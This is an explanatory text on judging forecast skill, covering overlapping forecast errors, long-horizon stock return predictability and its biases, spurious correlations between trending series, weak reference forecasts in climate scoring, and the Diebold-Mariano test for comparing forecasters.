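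Overlapping forecasts carry much less information than their number suggests. When forecast errors are sums of $h$ independent steps, their correlations (counted as in the formula for the effective number) add up to exactly $h$. For estimating the average error, which shows whether forecasts run too high or too low, $n$ forecasts in a long record therefore count as $n/h$, the number of periods that don't overlap. For the average squared error, the effective number is about $1.5\,n/h$ if the steps are normally distributed, because the correlation between two squared errors is then the square of the correlation between the errors. Ten years of monthly forecasts with a twelve-month horizon thus count as about 10 independent forecasts for detecting a tendency to run too high, and about 15 for estimating the average squared error.

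### Predicting stock returns from prices

Economists have studied overlap most closely in the debate over whether anyone can predict stock returns. A common predictor is the dividend yield, the past year's dividends divided by the share price, which is high when shares are cheap. In *Dividend Yields and Expected Stock Returns* (1988), Fama and French reported that the yield accounts for a larger share of the variation in returns, known as $R^2$, when returns are measured over longer periods. Monthly returns are mostly noise, and economists hoped that a signal too faint to detect over one month would be detectable over several years.

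The usual test is a regression of the return over the next $J$ months on today's value of the predictor $X_t$:

$$R_{t:t+J} = \alpha_J + \beta_J X_t + \varepsilon_{t:t+J}$$

If $\beta_J$ is zero, the predictor is useless. Fifty years of data contain only 10 five-year returns that don't overlap, but starting a new five-year period every month gives close to 600 observations.

The error in the estimate of $\beta_J$ depends on the average of the products $X_t\,\varepsilon_{t:t+J}$, with $X_t$ measured from its mean. If returns are unpredictable, the correlation between two of these products $j$ months apart is the overlap correlation $(J-j)/J$ times $\rho_j$, the predictor's own autocorrelation at lag $j$. (The runs of hits in the analyst's 120 calls followed the same multiplication.) Applying the effective number to these products gives the variance of the overlapping estimate relative to the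 one from separate periods:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_{\text{overlapping}})}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_{\text{separate}})} = \frac{1}{J} + \frac{2}{J^2}\sum_{j=1}^{J-1}(J-j)\rho_j$$

The term $1/J$ is the gain that $J$ times as many observations would bring if all of them were independent. A positive sum offsets some or all of that gain. If the predictor has no autocorrelation, the sum is zero. If the predictor barely changes from month to month, every $\rho_j$ is close to 1, the sum approaches $J(J-1)/2$, and the ratio approaches $1/J + (J-1)/J = 1$, so overlap brings almost no gain.

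For 50 years of data, five-year returns and an AR(1) predictor, the formula gives:

| Predictor's autocorrelation from month to month | Variance ratio | Equivalent number of separate periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 205 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 37 |
| 0.991 | 0.84 | 12 |

The last row corresponds to the best-known valuation measure, the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE), which divides the share price by average earnings over the past ten years. Using all 600 months instead of 10 separate five-year periods adds the equivalent of about two observations. With ten-year returns, using every month turns 5 separate periods into the equivalent of about 7. Extending a chart of CAPE and subsequent ten-year returns by 17 annual starting dates gives it 17 more points but fewer than two more separate decades. Neighbouring points lie close together because neither CAPE nor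 the return has had time to change much, so the chart seems to show a far firmer relationship than the data support.

Estimates for different horizons are also highly correlated. Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw (2005), in *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability*, calculated that if returns are unpredictable and the predictor is as persistent as the dividend yield, the one-year and five-year estimates have a correlation of 94%. If chance pushes up the one-year coefficient, it pushes up the five-year one too, and both the coefficients and $R^2$ grow roughly in proportion to the horizon. Chance would therefore also tend to produce the rising $R^2$ that Fama and French found.

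### Corrected standard errors that are still too small

Economists have long known that overlapping errors are correlated, and they rarely use the textbook standard error for them. Hansen and Hodrick (1980), in *Forward Exchange Rates as Optimal Predictors of Future Spot Rates*, addressed this for three-month currency forecasts. Their method estimates the autocovariances of the products from the data and adds them up to lag $J-1$, the last lag with overlap. The sum can be negative, which is impossible for a variance. The more popular Newey–West method prevents this by giving less weight to longer lags.

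Both methods work when the horizon is a small fraction of the record. In simulations of 50 years of unpredictable monthly returns, with a predictor as persistent as CAPE, Newey–West performed worse as the horizon grew:

| Horizon in months | Average Newey–West standard error, as a share of the true one | t-value needed in place of 1.96 | Chance of a t-value below −1.96 (should be 2.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
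| 12 | 72% | 2.67 | 6.6% |
| 24 | 67% | 2.94 | 7.3% |
| 36 | 63% | 3.19 | 9.5% |
| 48 | 59% | 3.67 | 10.6% |
| 60 | 55% | 3.98 | 12.1% |

A t-value is the estimate divided by its standard error, so a standard error estimated at 55% of its true value inflates t-values by a factor of 1.8. This alone would raise the significance threshold from 1.96 to about 3.5. The actual threshold is nearly 4 because the estimated standard error also varies a lot between samples. At 60 months its standard deviation was about 30% of its average, and the samples in which it happens to be small produce the largest t-values. Since the problem worsens with the horizon, a researcher who tries several horizons will tend to find "significant" predictability at the long ones.

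Ang and Bekaert, in *Stock Return Predictability*, explain why the standard errors are too small. Sample autocorrelations are too low in short records, which affects both the Hansen–Hodrick and Newey–West methods. Newey–West also gives less weight to longer lags, although they should count in full under the hypothesis of no predictability. In their simulations of 104 quarters, with five-year returns and constant expected excess returns, a test at the 5% level had a false-positive rate of 34% with Newey–West and 37% with Hansen–Hodrick. With 267 quarters, nearly 67 years, both rates were still about 19%.

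In US data from 1883 to 2016, the inverse of CAPE accounts for about 20% of the variation in ten-year returns. Newey–West t-values at the longer horizons lie between 3.5 and 4.9, but t-values using standard errors based on the variance formula above are close to 2. Simulated returns with no predictability produce a coefficient at least as large as the observed one about 10% of the time, so the evidence that CAPE predicts returns is suggestive at best.

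### Bias in the estimate itself

A better standard error doesn't correct bias in the estimate itself. The estimated persistence $\rho$ of a predictor is usually too low, by about $(1+3\rho)/T$ for a record of $T$ months, and this bias carries over to $\beta_J$ when the predictor contains the share price. A surprise jump in prices raises the return and lowers the dividend-price ratio in the same month, so surprises in the return and the ratio are negatively correlated.

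The economist Robert Stambaugh worked out the resulting bias for one-month returns. Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2020), in *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions*, extended the result to overlapping returns over $J$ months:

$$E[\hat\beta_J - \beta_J] = -\frac{1}{T}\left[J(1+\rho) + 2\rho\,\frac{1-\rho^J}{1-\rho}\right]\frac{\sigma_{uv}}{\sigma_v^2}$$

Here $\rho$ is the predictor's monthly autocorrelation, $\sigma_{uv}$ is the covariance between surprises in returns and in the predictor, and $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of the predictor's surprises. At $J = 1$, the bracket reduces to $1+3\rho$. For the dividend-price ratio, $\sigma_{uv}$ is negative, so the bias is positive and creates apparent predictability. When $\rho$ is close to 1, the bracket is close to $4J$, so the bias grows almost in proportion to the horizon. In the US data for 1947 to 2009, the formula gives a five-year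 bias of about 0.31 from persistence alone.

Boudoukh and colleagues then adjusted the coefficients on the dividend-price ratio for 1968 to 2017:

| Horizon in months | Estimated coefficient | After subtracting the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | −0.001 |
| 12 | 0.074 | −0.004 |
| 36 | 0.203 | −0.030 |
| 60 | 0.354 | −0.034 |

A coefficient of 0.354 means that when the ratio is 10% higher, the return over the next five years is roughly 3.5 percentage points higher. This relationship disappears after the adjustment.

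Overlap makes the bias worse, which is surprising because it adds observations. The estimate from overlapping periods is up to 20% more biased than the one from separate periods, depending on the horizon and on $\rho$. At a five-year horizon, the difference is 20% when $\rho = 0.95$ but close to zero when $\rho$ is as high as it is for the dividend-price ratio. Most of the bias in the table therefore comes from the predictor's persistence and the length of the horizon, and using separate periods would remove little of it.

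The adjustment may also subtract too much, because it assumes that returns are unpredictable, and the bias in regressions on valuation ratios is smaller if returns are partly predictable. With 600 months and $\rho = 0.99$, the bias is 28% smaller when the predictor accounts for 0.5% of the variation in monthly returns. Applying this smaller correction to the five-year coefficient would leave about 0.07 instead of −0.03, still only a fifth of the original estimate. The five-year coefficient on the earnings-price ratio instead rose from 0.140 to 0.152 after an adjustment that also allowed for the way returns predict later earnings, though it remained statistically insignificant.

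Israel works for AQR Capital Management, an investment firm with an interest in what its clients believe about timing the market, and the paper carries the firm's disclosure. However, anyone can check the formula by simulation, and it agreed closely with the paper's 100,000 simulated histories except in very short samples.

### The defence of long-horizon predictability

John Cochrane, a prominent defender of return predictability, devoted his 2011 presidential address to the American Finance Association to the subject. According to Boudoukh and colleagues, he acknowledged the problems with standard errors but stressed that the coefficients are economically large and increase with the horizon. A large effect can matter to an investor even when its t-value is unimpressive. However, the bias calculation shows that a persistent predictor with no forecasting power also produces large coefficients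 that grow with the horizon, so their size doesn't establish predictability. The accounting argument for predictability is that if shares are expensive relative to dividends, either dividends will grow quickly or future returns will be low. Dividend yields have been poor at predicting dividend growth, so the usual conclusion is that they must reflect expected returns. The bias calculation doesn't answer this argument, which rests on different evidence.

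Other defenders looked for better tests. Hodrick (1992), in *Dividend Yields and Expected Stock Returns*, a reply of sorts to Fama and French under the same main title, avoided estimating autocovariances by rearranging the sum. Under the hypothesis of no predictability, a $J$-month error is a sum of $J$ monthly surprises $u$. The surprise in month $t+1$ belongs to every return period that started in the previous $J$ months, so across the whole regression it is multiplied by the sum of the predictor's last $J$ values:

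$$w_t = u_{t+1}\,(X_t + X_{t-1} + \dots + X_{t-J+1})$$

The monthly surprises don't overlap, so the terms $w_t$ are uncorrelated and the average of their squares gives the variance directly. In Hodrick's simulations of four-year returns, the threshold for a one-sided 5% test was 3.83 for the Hansen–Hodrick statistic and 1.92 for the rearranged version, compared with 1.645 in theory.

Hodrick applied both to US returns from 1929 to 1987. At four years, the statistic for the dividend yield fell from 4.6 to 2.9, still well above its simulated threshold. At one year it was 1.6, below the threshold of 2.0. A joint test of all five horizons rejected the hypothesis of no predictability, and Hodrick concluded that the evidence on the whole favoured predictability. A reversed regression, of the one-month return on the sum of the past $J$ dividend yields, fell just short of significance in its joint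 test. Its one-month returns do not overlap, but Boudoukh and colleagues later showed that its coefficient, once rescaled, is more biased than the ordinary overlapping one, by 25% to 100% at five years.

Hodrick's standard error is correct only if returns are unpredictable, which is enough for testing whether they are predictable but a problem for estimating how large $\beta_J$ is. Britten-Jones, Neuberger and Nolte (2011), in *Improved Inference in Regression with Overlapping Observations*, showed how to transform the predictors so that regressing one-period returns on them gives exactly the same coefficient as the overlapping regression. Ordinary software can then calculate the standard error. In simulations with 100 observations, twelve-period returns and a predictor with an autocorrelation of 0.8, the 95% confidence intervals from Newey–West and Hansen–Hodrick contained the true coefficient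 only 76% to 78% of the time, compared with 94.8% for the transformed regression. When returns were predictable, with a one-period $R^2$ of 20%, the transformed regression's intervals contained it about 84% of the time, compared with 73% for the usual methods.

Britten-Jones and colleagues tried the method on Robert Shiller's long record of US stock prices and earnings, for 1881 to 2008. They found that the past ten years' return seemed to predict the next ten years' with a t-value of −2.7, which shrank to −1.4 after the transformation. The coefficient on the price-earnings ratio remained significant, with a t-value between −2.1 and −3.1 depending on the standard error. An apparent tendency for countries' stock markets to reverse their relative performance over six years went from a t-value of −5.4 to between −1.6 and −2.0. The method leaves the bias in the coefficient untouched, and a persistent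 valuation ratio is where that bias is largest, so the surviving result for the price-earnings ratio is weaker than its t-value suggests. (Britten-Jones worked for another investment firm, BlackRock.)

### Later re-examinations

Ang and Bekaert applied Hodrick's standard errors to data for the United States, Britain, France and Germany. In the simulations of 104 quarters, these errors had a false-positive rate of 4.7%, compared with 34% and 37% for the older methods. For US returns from 1935 to 1990, the dividend yield predicted five-year returns with a t-value of 2.8, but this fell to 1.4 when they extended the data to 2001. They attributed the strong long-horizon predictability that John Campbell had reported in the three European markets to Newey–West standard errors. They did find predictability at short horizons when they combined the dividend yield with the short-term interest rate.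 In all four countries, high interest rates were followed by low returns.

A failure to find predictability is informative only if the test could have found it. Using the model that best fitted the data, Ang and Bekaert calculated that a test of five-year returns would detect real predictability by the dividend yield 16% of the time with 104 quarters of data and 62% of the time with 267. The negative result for 1975 to 2001 is therefore very weak evidence against predictability, and the test for 1935 to 2001 could have missed a real effect. In the same model, changing expected excess returns account for about 61% of the variation in the price-dividend ratio. Ang and Bekaert therefore accept much of what the defenders believe about why prices move, but dispute whether regressions of long-horizon returns on the dividend yield can show it.

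*Taking Stock of Long-Horizon Predictability Tests* (Kostakis, Magdalinos and Stamatogiannis, 2022) presents a test that remains valid whether the predictor is stationary, a random walk or something in between. In monthly data, the earnings-price ratio, the book-to-market ratio and two interest-rate measures predicted the US market at short horizons. The evidence weakened as the horizon grew and disappeared with annual returns. In simulations, tests with the correct false-positive rate detected real predictability less often at longer horizons, which undercuts the original reason for using long returns.

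Researchers who still want a long-horizon forecast can model the monthly relationships and project them forward. Hodrick did this with returns, dividend yields and interest rates from 1952 to 1987. About 6% of the variation in monthly returns was predictable, and the model implied that this share would rise to 39% for four-year returns. This method uses every month without overlap, and its five-year coefficients are less biased than those of the direct regression, although the advantage is small for very persistent predictors. But the 39% comes from the model rather than from observed four-year returns, so it is wrong if the modelled monthly relationships are wrong. The data also contain few separate four-year periods to check it against.

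## Trends, shifting base rates and drifting averages

In the regressions on valuation ratios, the predictor wandered but the monthly returns did not. Many forecasters predict quantities that wander or trend, such as price levels, exchange rates and temperatures in a warming climate. The corrections described so far widen the error bars around a score that is fair on average. They don't help if the score itself is misleading or if the average loss doesn't settle toward a stable value, and both can happen when the series isn't stationary.

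### Unrelated series that move together

Between 1866 and 1911, the death rate and the share of marriages held in the Church of England both fell fairly steadily. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, calculated a correlation of 0.95 between them. If the true correlation were zero and the 46 years were independent, the standard error would be 0.147, so the result would be more than six standard errors from zero. Yule thought the correlation was "simply a fluke" that would disappear over a much longer period, though someone could argue that the progress of science reduced both church weddings and mortality.

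Yule's explanation starts with two slow waves of the same length, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Over a whole cycle their correlation is zero. But in a window much shorter than a cycle, each wave is almost a straight line, so the correlation is close to +1 or −1, depending on where the window falls. Yule then correlated pairs of random series, each ten values long. The correlations had a standard deviation of 0.32, as the textbook formula predicts. When Yule added up the random numbers to make random walks, the standard deviation rose to 0.51. When the steps within each walk were also correlated, more than a third of the correlations were beyond ±0.9.

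Longer records don't solve this problem. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, simulated 5,000 pairs of unrelated walks at each of several lengths. The standard deviation of the correlation was about 0.49 at both 100 and 2,000 steps, and 40% of the correlations at 2,000 steps were beyond ±0.5. Rank correlations, which use only the order of the values, were somewhat smaller, but ordinary 5% tests on them still gave a significant result about 94% of the time. A random walk of 2,000 steps looks like one of 100 steps drawn on a larger scale, so the extra values only add detail to the same few swings. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, explained that each shock affects every later value of its series. They also proved that the usual shuffling test fails. It compares the observed association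 with those found after shuffling one series, but a shuffled random walk no longer wanders, so it is the wrong kind of series to compare with.

Economists took up the problem after Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious regressions in econometrics*, simulated it with regressions. They generated random walks of 50 steps and regressed one on between one and five others, all unrelated, 100 times for each number. They then repeated this with the changes from step to step. A 5% test found a relationship this often:

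| Number of unrelated explanatory series | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks (levels) | 76% | 78% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Changes in the random walks | 8% | 4% | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| Average adjusted $R^2$, levels | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

In a separate run with one explanatory series, the absolute t-value averaged 4.5 instead of the expected 0.8. Granger and Newbold concluded that a t-value would have to reach about 11.2, instead of 2.0, to be significant.

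A forecaster's record can be spurious in the same way. Suppose a forecaster's predictions of an exchange rate follow a random walk unrelated to the actual rate. Positive and negative correlations are equally likely, so about one in five such forecasters will have a correlation above +0.5 with the outcomes. If the actual rate also follows a random walk, someone who repeats last month's rate as the forecast will typically have a correlation of about 0.97 over 120 months, although those forecasts contain no information about how the rate will change next.

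Persistent stationary series have a milder version of the problem. Granger and Newbold quote a formula for the variance of the correlation between two unrelated AR(1) series of length $T$ with lag-1 autocorrelations $\phi$ and $\phi^*$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) \approx \frac{1}{T}\,\frac{1+\phi\phi^*}{1-\phi\phi^*}$$

This is the shortcut for the effective number, with $\phi\phi^*$ as the autocorrelation. If $\phi$ and $\phi^*$ are both 0.9, then 120 pairs of values count as about 13, and the standard deviation of the correlation is 0.28. With 1,200 pairs it falls to 0.09, so for stationary series, chance correlations eventually shrink as the record gets longer. They remain a problem for anyone who compares many series over a short period. Tonini, Chiaromonte and Giovannelli (2022), in *On the impact of serial dependence on penalized regression methods*, generated ten unrelated AR(1) series of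 100 values each and found that the largest correlation between any two rose with persistence.

### What the forecaster has to beat

Squared errors are less likely to mislead than correlations, because forecasts that wander independently of the outcomes will have large errors. But a trend or a random walk can make an otherwise reasonable reference forecast very weak.

Take a random walk with $n$ values and compare each value with the average of the whole period. The average squared distance from a mean is half the average squared difference between all pairs of values. Two values of a random walk that are $k$ steps apart have an expected squared difference of $k$ step variances, so

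$$\frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|i-j|\,\sigma^2 = \frac{n^2-1}{6n}\,\sigma^2 \approx \frac{n}{6}\,\sigma^2$$

For a random walk of 120 values, the period average has an expected squared error of 20 step variances. A forecast of "no change" has an expected squared error of one step variance, so its skill score against the period average is $1 - 1/20 = 0.95$. With 600 values, the score would be 0.99. The "no change" forecast only repeats the last value, so it scores zero against a reference that does the same.

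Other common references are also weak for a random walk. The table uses expected errors over 120 values, measured in step variances:

| Reference forecast | Expected squared error | Skill score of "no change" |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the whole period | 20 | 0.95 |
| Average of all values up to the forecast date | 20.5 | 0.95 |
| Straight trend line fitted afterwards | 8 | 0.87 |
| Average of the last 12 values | 4.5 | 0.78 |
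| Last value | 1 | 0 |

A weak reference also makes the differences between forecasters look small. A forecaster whose squared error is two step variances, twice that of "no change", still has a skill score of 0.90 against the period average, but a score of −1 against "no change".

Granger and Newbold point out that "no change" often forecasts economic series adequately, which is why economists use it as a benchmark. But the long-run average is sometimes harder to beat. In an AR(1) series with variance $\sigma_y^2$, the expected squared error at horizon $h$ is $2\sigma_y^2(1-\phi^h)$ for the "no change" forecast and $\sigma_y^2$ for the long-run average, so "no change" has the smaller error only if $\phi^h$ is above one half. When $\phi = 0.9$, its error is a fifth of the average's error one step ahead but 1.4 times as large twelve steps ahead. An evaluator who doesn't know how persistent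 the series is can calculate both references and measure skill against the one with the smaller error.

Shifting base rates also make probability forecasts look more skilful. Suppose an event happens 10% of the time in the first half of a record and 90% of the time in the second. A forecaster who knows only the current base rate forecasts 10% throughout the first half and 90% throughout the second, for an expected Brier score of 0.09. A reference forecast of 50%, the frequency over the whole record, scores 0.25, so the forecaster's skill score is $1 - 0.09/0.25 = 0.64$. Yet within each half, the forecaster can't tell which occasions are more likely to bring the event. A mechanical rule that forecasts the event's frequency over the last ten occasions would have a skill score of about 0.55 in a record of 200 occasions, without using any information about why the base rate changed.

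Hamill and Juras found the same effect using two places instead of the two halves. They imagined two islands, one warm and one cold, where the best possible forecast is a random draw from the island's own climate. They simulated 40,000 days on each and scored forecasts of whether the temperature would be above zero. Three standard measures, including the Brier skill score, showed skill, and the measured skill grew as the islands' climates moved further apart. If the chance of a temperature above zero is 90% on one island and 10% on the other, the Brier calculation is the same as the one above.

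Hamill and Juras also measured the effect on 25 winters of real rain forecasts for the United States. They used the equitable threat score, which divides the number of correct forecasts of an event by the number of times it was forecast or occurred, after adjusting for hits due to chance. For forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain, the score was about 0.415 when they pooled the whole country. It fell to about 0.28 when they divided the country into six groups of places with similar rainfall and averaged the groups' scores. Most places scored well below the pooled figure. Part of the reason is that places where heavy rain is common supply most of the hits and have better forecasts, so they dominate the pooled score.

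### Credit for a warming climate

Forecasters often express temperature as an anomaly, the difference from the average of a fixed period, and that average lags behind a warming trend. In *Influence of Trends on Weeks 3-4 Temperature Prediction*, Cheng, Albers and colleagues show that when the fixed period is 1981–2010 and the forecasts are for 2011–2020, anomalies in the United States tend to be warm, and warm spells become more common and more persistent. *Influence of trends on subseasonal temperature prediction skill* (2022) notes that evaluators commonly assume that the distribution of temperatures stays the same throughout the test period.

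A little warming is enough to produce apparent skill. If the climate has warmed by half a standard deviation since the reference period, the chance of a "warmer than normal" week is about 69%, not 50%. A forecaster who says 69% every week will have a skill score of about 0.15 against the old climate. With warming of a full standard deviation, the score would be 0.47. Cheng's *Influence of Trends on S2S Temperature Prediction* replaces the fixed average with a sliding 20-year one. In 2020, the average for 1981–2010 is about 25 years out of date, while the average of the preceding 20 years is only about ten. If the warming were steady, this would cut the apparent skill in the first example from 0.15 to about 0.03.

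Other researchers remove the trend. *S2S-JEPA* (2026), which presents a machine-learning model for forecasting several weeks ahead, fits one straight line to the temperature forecasts and another to the observations, then subtracts each line from its data "so that the warming trend does not count as skill". For its main results, it does not remove the trends in pressure and rainfall, because they are relatively weak.

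Whether a forecast should get credit for the trend depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A model that reproduces the observed warming has got something right, and a farmer deciding what to plant may not care why a forecast of a warm spring was correct. But the warming is a single fact, like the commentator's long rise in the market, and scoring forecasts over a long record counts it many times. In *Trends, Skill, and Sources of Skill in Initialized Climate Forecasts*, Tippett and Becker (2024) found that seasonal forecasts of global temperature for 1991–2024 from a group of North American models also had skill beyond the long-term trend. That skill came mainly from El Niño and La Niña, the warm and cool phases of the tropical Pacific, and was lowest for the northern summer.

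### Averages that do not settle

A better reference makes the skill score fairer, but the average loss may still have no long-run value. An average of random-walk values shows why. The first step is part of every later value, the second step is part of all but one, and so on. The variance of the average of $n$ values, measured from the starting point, is

$$\frac{(n+1)(2n+1)}{6n}\,\sigma^2 \approx \frac{n}{3}\,\sigma^2$$

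The variance of a random walk's average is 4.5 step variances for 12 values, 40.5 for 120 and about 200 for 600, so the average becomes less certain as the record grows. The textbook standard error stays about the same, because the sample variance is about $n/6$ step variances and dividing it by $n$ leaves one sixth at any length. With 120 values, the textbook standard error is about 0.4 of a typical step, while the average's true standard deviation is about 6.4 steps.

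The effective number of forecasts does not help either. The estimated lag-1 autocorrelation of a random walk is typically about 0.95 with 120 values and 0.99 with 600. The shortcut then gives an effective number of about three in both cases, despite the fivefold increase in data. Even that number is misleading, because a random walk has no long-run mean to estimate.

This affects forecast evaluation only when the losses themselves wander. Those of "no change" on a random walk don't, so its average loss settles quickly. Now suppose one economist always forecasts inflation of 2% and another always forecasts 4%. If inflation turns out to be $y$, the difference between their squared errors is

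$$(2-y)^2 - (4-y)^2 = 4(y-3)$$

If inflation moves like a random walk, so does this loss differential. After ten years, the leading forecaster is the one on whose side of 3% average inflation fell, and that lead doesn't guarantee another over the next ten years. The usual tests for comparing two forecasters require a loss differential with a stable average, so they aren't valid here.

Many series move between regimes, long periods in which conditions stay much the same. Suppose that the stock market alternates between rising and falling regimes, with a 1 in 24 chance of a switch each month, so that regimes last two years on average. Someone who always says "up" is right throughout the rising regimes and wrong throughout the falling ones, so the hits have an autocorrelation of $1 - 2/24 = 0.92$ from one month to the next. By the shortcut, 120 monthly calls count as 5.2 independent ones, or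 about one for each of the five regimes that ten years contain on average. More generally, if the chance of a switch is $q$, the shortcut gives $nq/(1-q)$ independent calls, which is close to the expected number of regimes, $nq$, when regimes are long.

An analyst who always said "up" could get 75 hits in 120 months because three rising phases lasted 25 months each and the falling ones were shorter. Those hits measure how long the rising phases lasted. A forecaster who switches from "up" to "down" when the market turns provides better evidence of skill, because each switch is a judgement that could have been wrong. But there are still only about five switches in ten years. Counting regimes is also useful only if future regimes resemble past ones. If a central bank changes how it controls inflation, a record that covers ten earlier regimes may be of little use.

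### What the remedies cost

The standard remedy for correlations is to compare the forecast change from the last known value with the actual change. In simulations by Granger and Newbold, this cut the false positive rate from 76–96% to 2–10%. It makes less difference for squared errors, because subtracting the last known value from both the forecast and the outcome does not change the error. The reference forecast does improve. The average change in a random walk is close to zero, so using it as the reference is almost the same as forecasting no change.

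Comparing changes discards information about levels. Two series may stay close together over decades, a relationship that economists call cointegration, while their monthly changes are mostly unrelated noise. A forecaster who understands that relationship may be right about a price in ten years but unable to predict next month's. Granger and Newbold cite a regression of British consumption on the money stock and autonomous expenditure, the part of spending that doesn't depend on income, for 1947 to 1962. In levels, the adjusted $R^2$ was 0.99. In changes, it was −0.03. They use this to show how misleading levels can be, but 16 years provide only 15 changes, too few to detect any but a fairly strong relationship. They also found that tests on changes can produce too many false positives, with rates of 7% to 13% when they added independent noise to each random walk. They recommend building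 models with both levels and changes and comparing the results. Tonini and colleagues instead fit a time series model to each series and work with what the models leave unexplained, but this makes it harder to estimate how the target depends on its own past.

Scoring within regimes removes the false skill in the base-rate example, because the forecaster has zero skill in each half. But someone who had predicted the jump from 10% to 90% a year in advance would also get zero, though that may have been the most valuable forecast in the record. Small samples are another problem, as Hamill and Juras acknowledge. If the evaluator estimates each regime's base rate from the outcomes being scored, the reference forecast is fitted to those outcomes. With ten occasions in each regime, its expected Brier score is 0.081, while a forecaster who knew and issued the true base rates would score 0.09 on average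 and appear to have a skill of −0.11. Hamill and Juras suggest using separate data for the base rate, or redefining the event so that its base rate is the same everywhere, such as "warmer than the local median". Redefining the event works for islands, but in a changing climate the local median goes out of date too.

The evaluator also has to decide where a regime begins and ends, usually after seeing the outcomes. Random walks have long stretches on one side of their average that look like regimes, so an evaluator who fits the boundaries to these stretches will find regimes where none exist.

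Trends cause a similar hindsight problem, because a trend line fitted to the whole record includes data from after each forecast date. Skill looks too high if the forecast uses this line, and too low if only the reference does. Risbey, Squire and colleagues (2021), in *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading*, warned that tests on past seasons probably overstate skill because they use observations that a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. *Data-driven Seasonal Climate Predictions via Variational Inference and Transformers* (2025) cites that warning when explaining how it removes a curved trend from its temperature data. Fitting separate lines to forecasts and observations, as *S2S-JEPA* does, also means that a model isn't penalized for warming too slowly. If the series is a random walk, removing a straight line leaves most of the false skill. In the table above,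 "no change" still scored 0.87.

Hamill and Juras recommend a check that works with any of these methods. Before scoring any forecaster, the evaluator should run a forecast with no skill, such as the local climatological frequency, through the same calculation and confirm that it scores zero. For a series that wanders, the no-skill forecast should be "no change", and a score of 0.95 would show that the reference is too weak.

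## Testing whether one forecaster beats another

Even when the reference forecast is sensible, a forecaster's lead over it may be luck. Until the 1990s economists rarely tested for this. They compared average errors and judged the forecaster with the smaller one better. Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, supplied a formal test that has since become routine. Kunst (2003), in *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy*, quotes their explanation for the earlier neglect, which was mainly that correlation of forecast errors across space and time makes formal comparison difficult.

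The Diebold–Mariano test avoids much of the difficulty by using only the loss differential, which is the difference between the two forecasters' losses in each period. It doesn't require knowing how the forecasts were made, so it works for surveys, market prices and expert judgement as well as for models. It allows many loss functions, and the forecasters' errors may be biased, far from normally distributed or correlated with each other.

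### The test step by step

Suppose that two economists, A and B, forecast inflation three quarters ahead, every quarter for three years. Their squared errors are:

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's loss | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B's loss | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
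| Loss differential | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The average loss differential $\bar d$ is 1.0 in B's favour, and B's skill score with A as the reference is 0.44. To see how uncertain that average is, the evaluator calculates the variance of the differentials and their autocovariances:

$$\hat\gamma_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=j+1}^{T}(d_t-\bar d)(d_{t-j}-\bar d)$$

Here $T$ is the number of forecasts and $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance. In the example $\hat\gamma_0 = 1.83$, $\hat\gamma_1 = 0.67$ and $\hat\gamma_2 = 0.58$. The estimated long-run variance and the test statistic are

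$$\hat V = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j, \qquad \mathrm{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V/T}}$$

Diebold and Mariano stop the sum at lag $h-1$, where $h$ is the horizon, because that is the last lag at which target periods overlap. With a horizon of three quarters, the sum stops at lag two.

Without the autocovariances, the standard error is $\sqrt{1.83/12} = 0.39$ and the statistic is 2.56. If the two economists were equally good, a value that large would occur by chance about 1% of the time, so B seems clearly better. Including the autocovariances raises $\hat V$ to $1.83 + 2(0.67+0.58) = 4.33$ and the standard error to 0.60. The statistic drops to 1.66, below the usual threshold of 1.96, and a value that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. The 12 differentials carry about as much information as five independent ones.

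In short records even the corrected variance tends to be too small. David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a small-sample correction in 1997 that multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{T+1-2h+h(h-1)/T}{T}}$$

and takes the threshold from Student's t distribution with $T-1$ degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. In the example the factor is 0.79, so the statistic falls to 1.32 and the threshold rises to 2.20. Chance would produce such a result about one time in five. The factor matters most when the horizon is long compared with the record. With 40 forecasts it is 0.99 for a horizon of one step and 0.71 for a horizon of twelve.

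The test assumes that the loss differential is stationary. Diebold argues that this is often a good approximation, partly because forecasters of the same quantity share much of their information. If both losses contain the same wandering component, it drops out of the difference, just as the difficulty of the weather dropped out when Geer subtracted one model's errors from the other's. Diebold also recommends checking the assumption by plotting the differentials, looking at their autocorrelations and testing for trends, breaks and random walks.

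### Estimating the long-run variance

Giving every autocovariance its full weight can make $\hat V$ too small when the horizon is long. If the 12 differentials came from forecasts nine quarters ahead, the sum would run to lag 8. The autocovariances at lags 4 to 8 are negative in this record, so $\hat V$ would shrink from 4.33 to 0.33 and the statistic would rise to 6.0, although the data are the same. If the sum ran to lag 11, the last one, $\hat V$ would be exactly zero, because the sample autocorrelations at all positive lags add up to −1/2 in any record.

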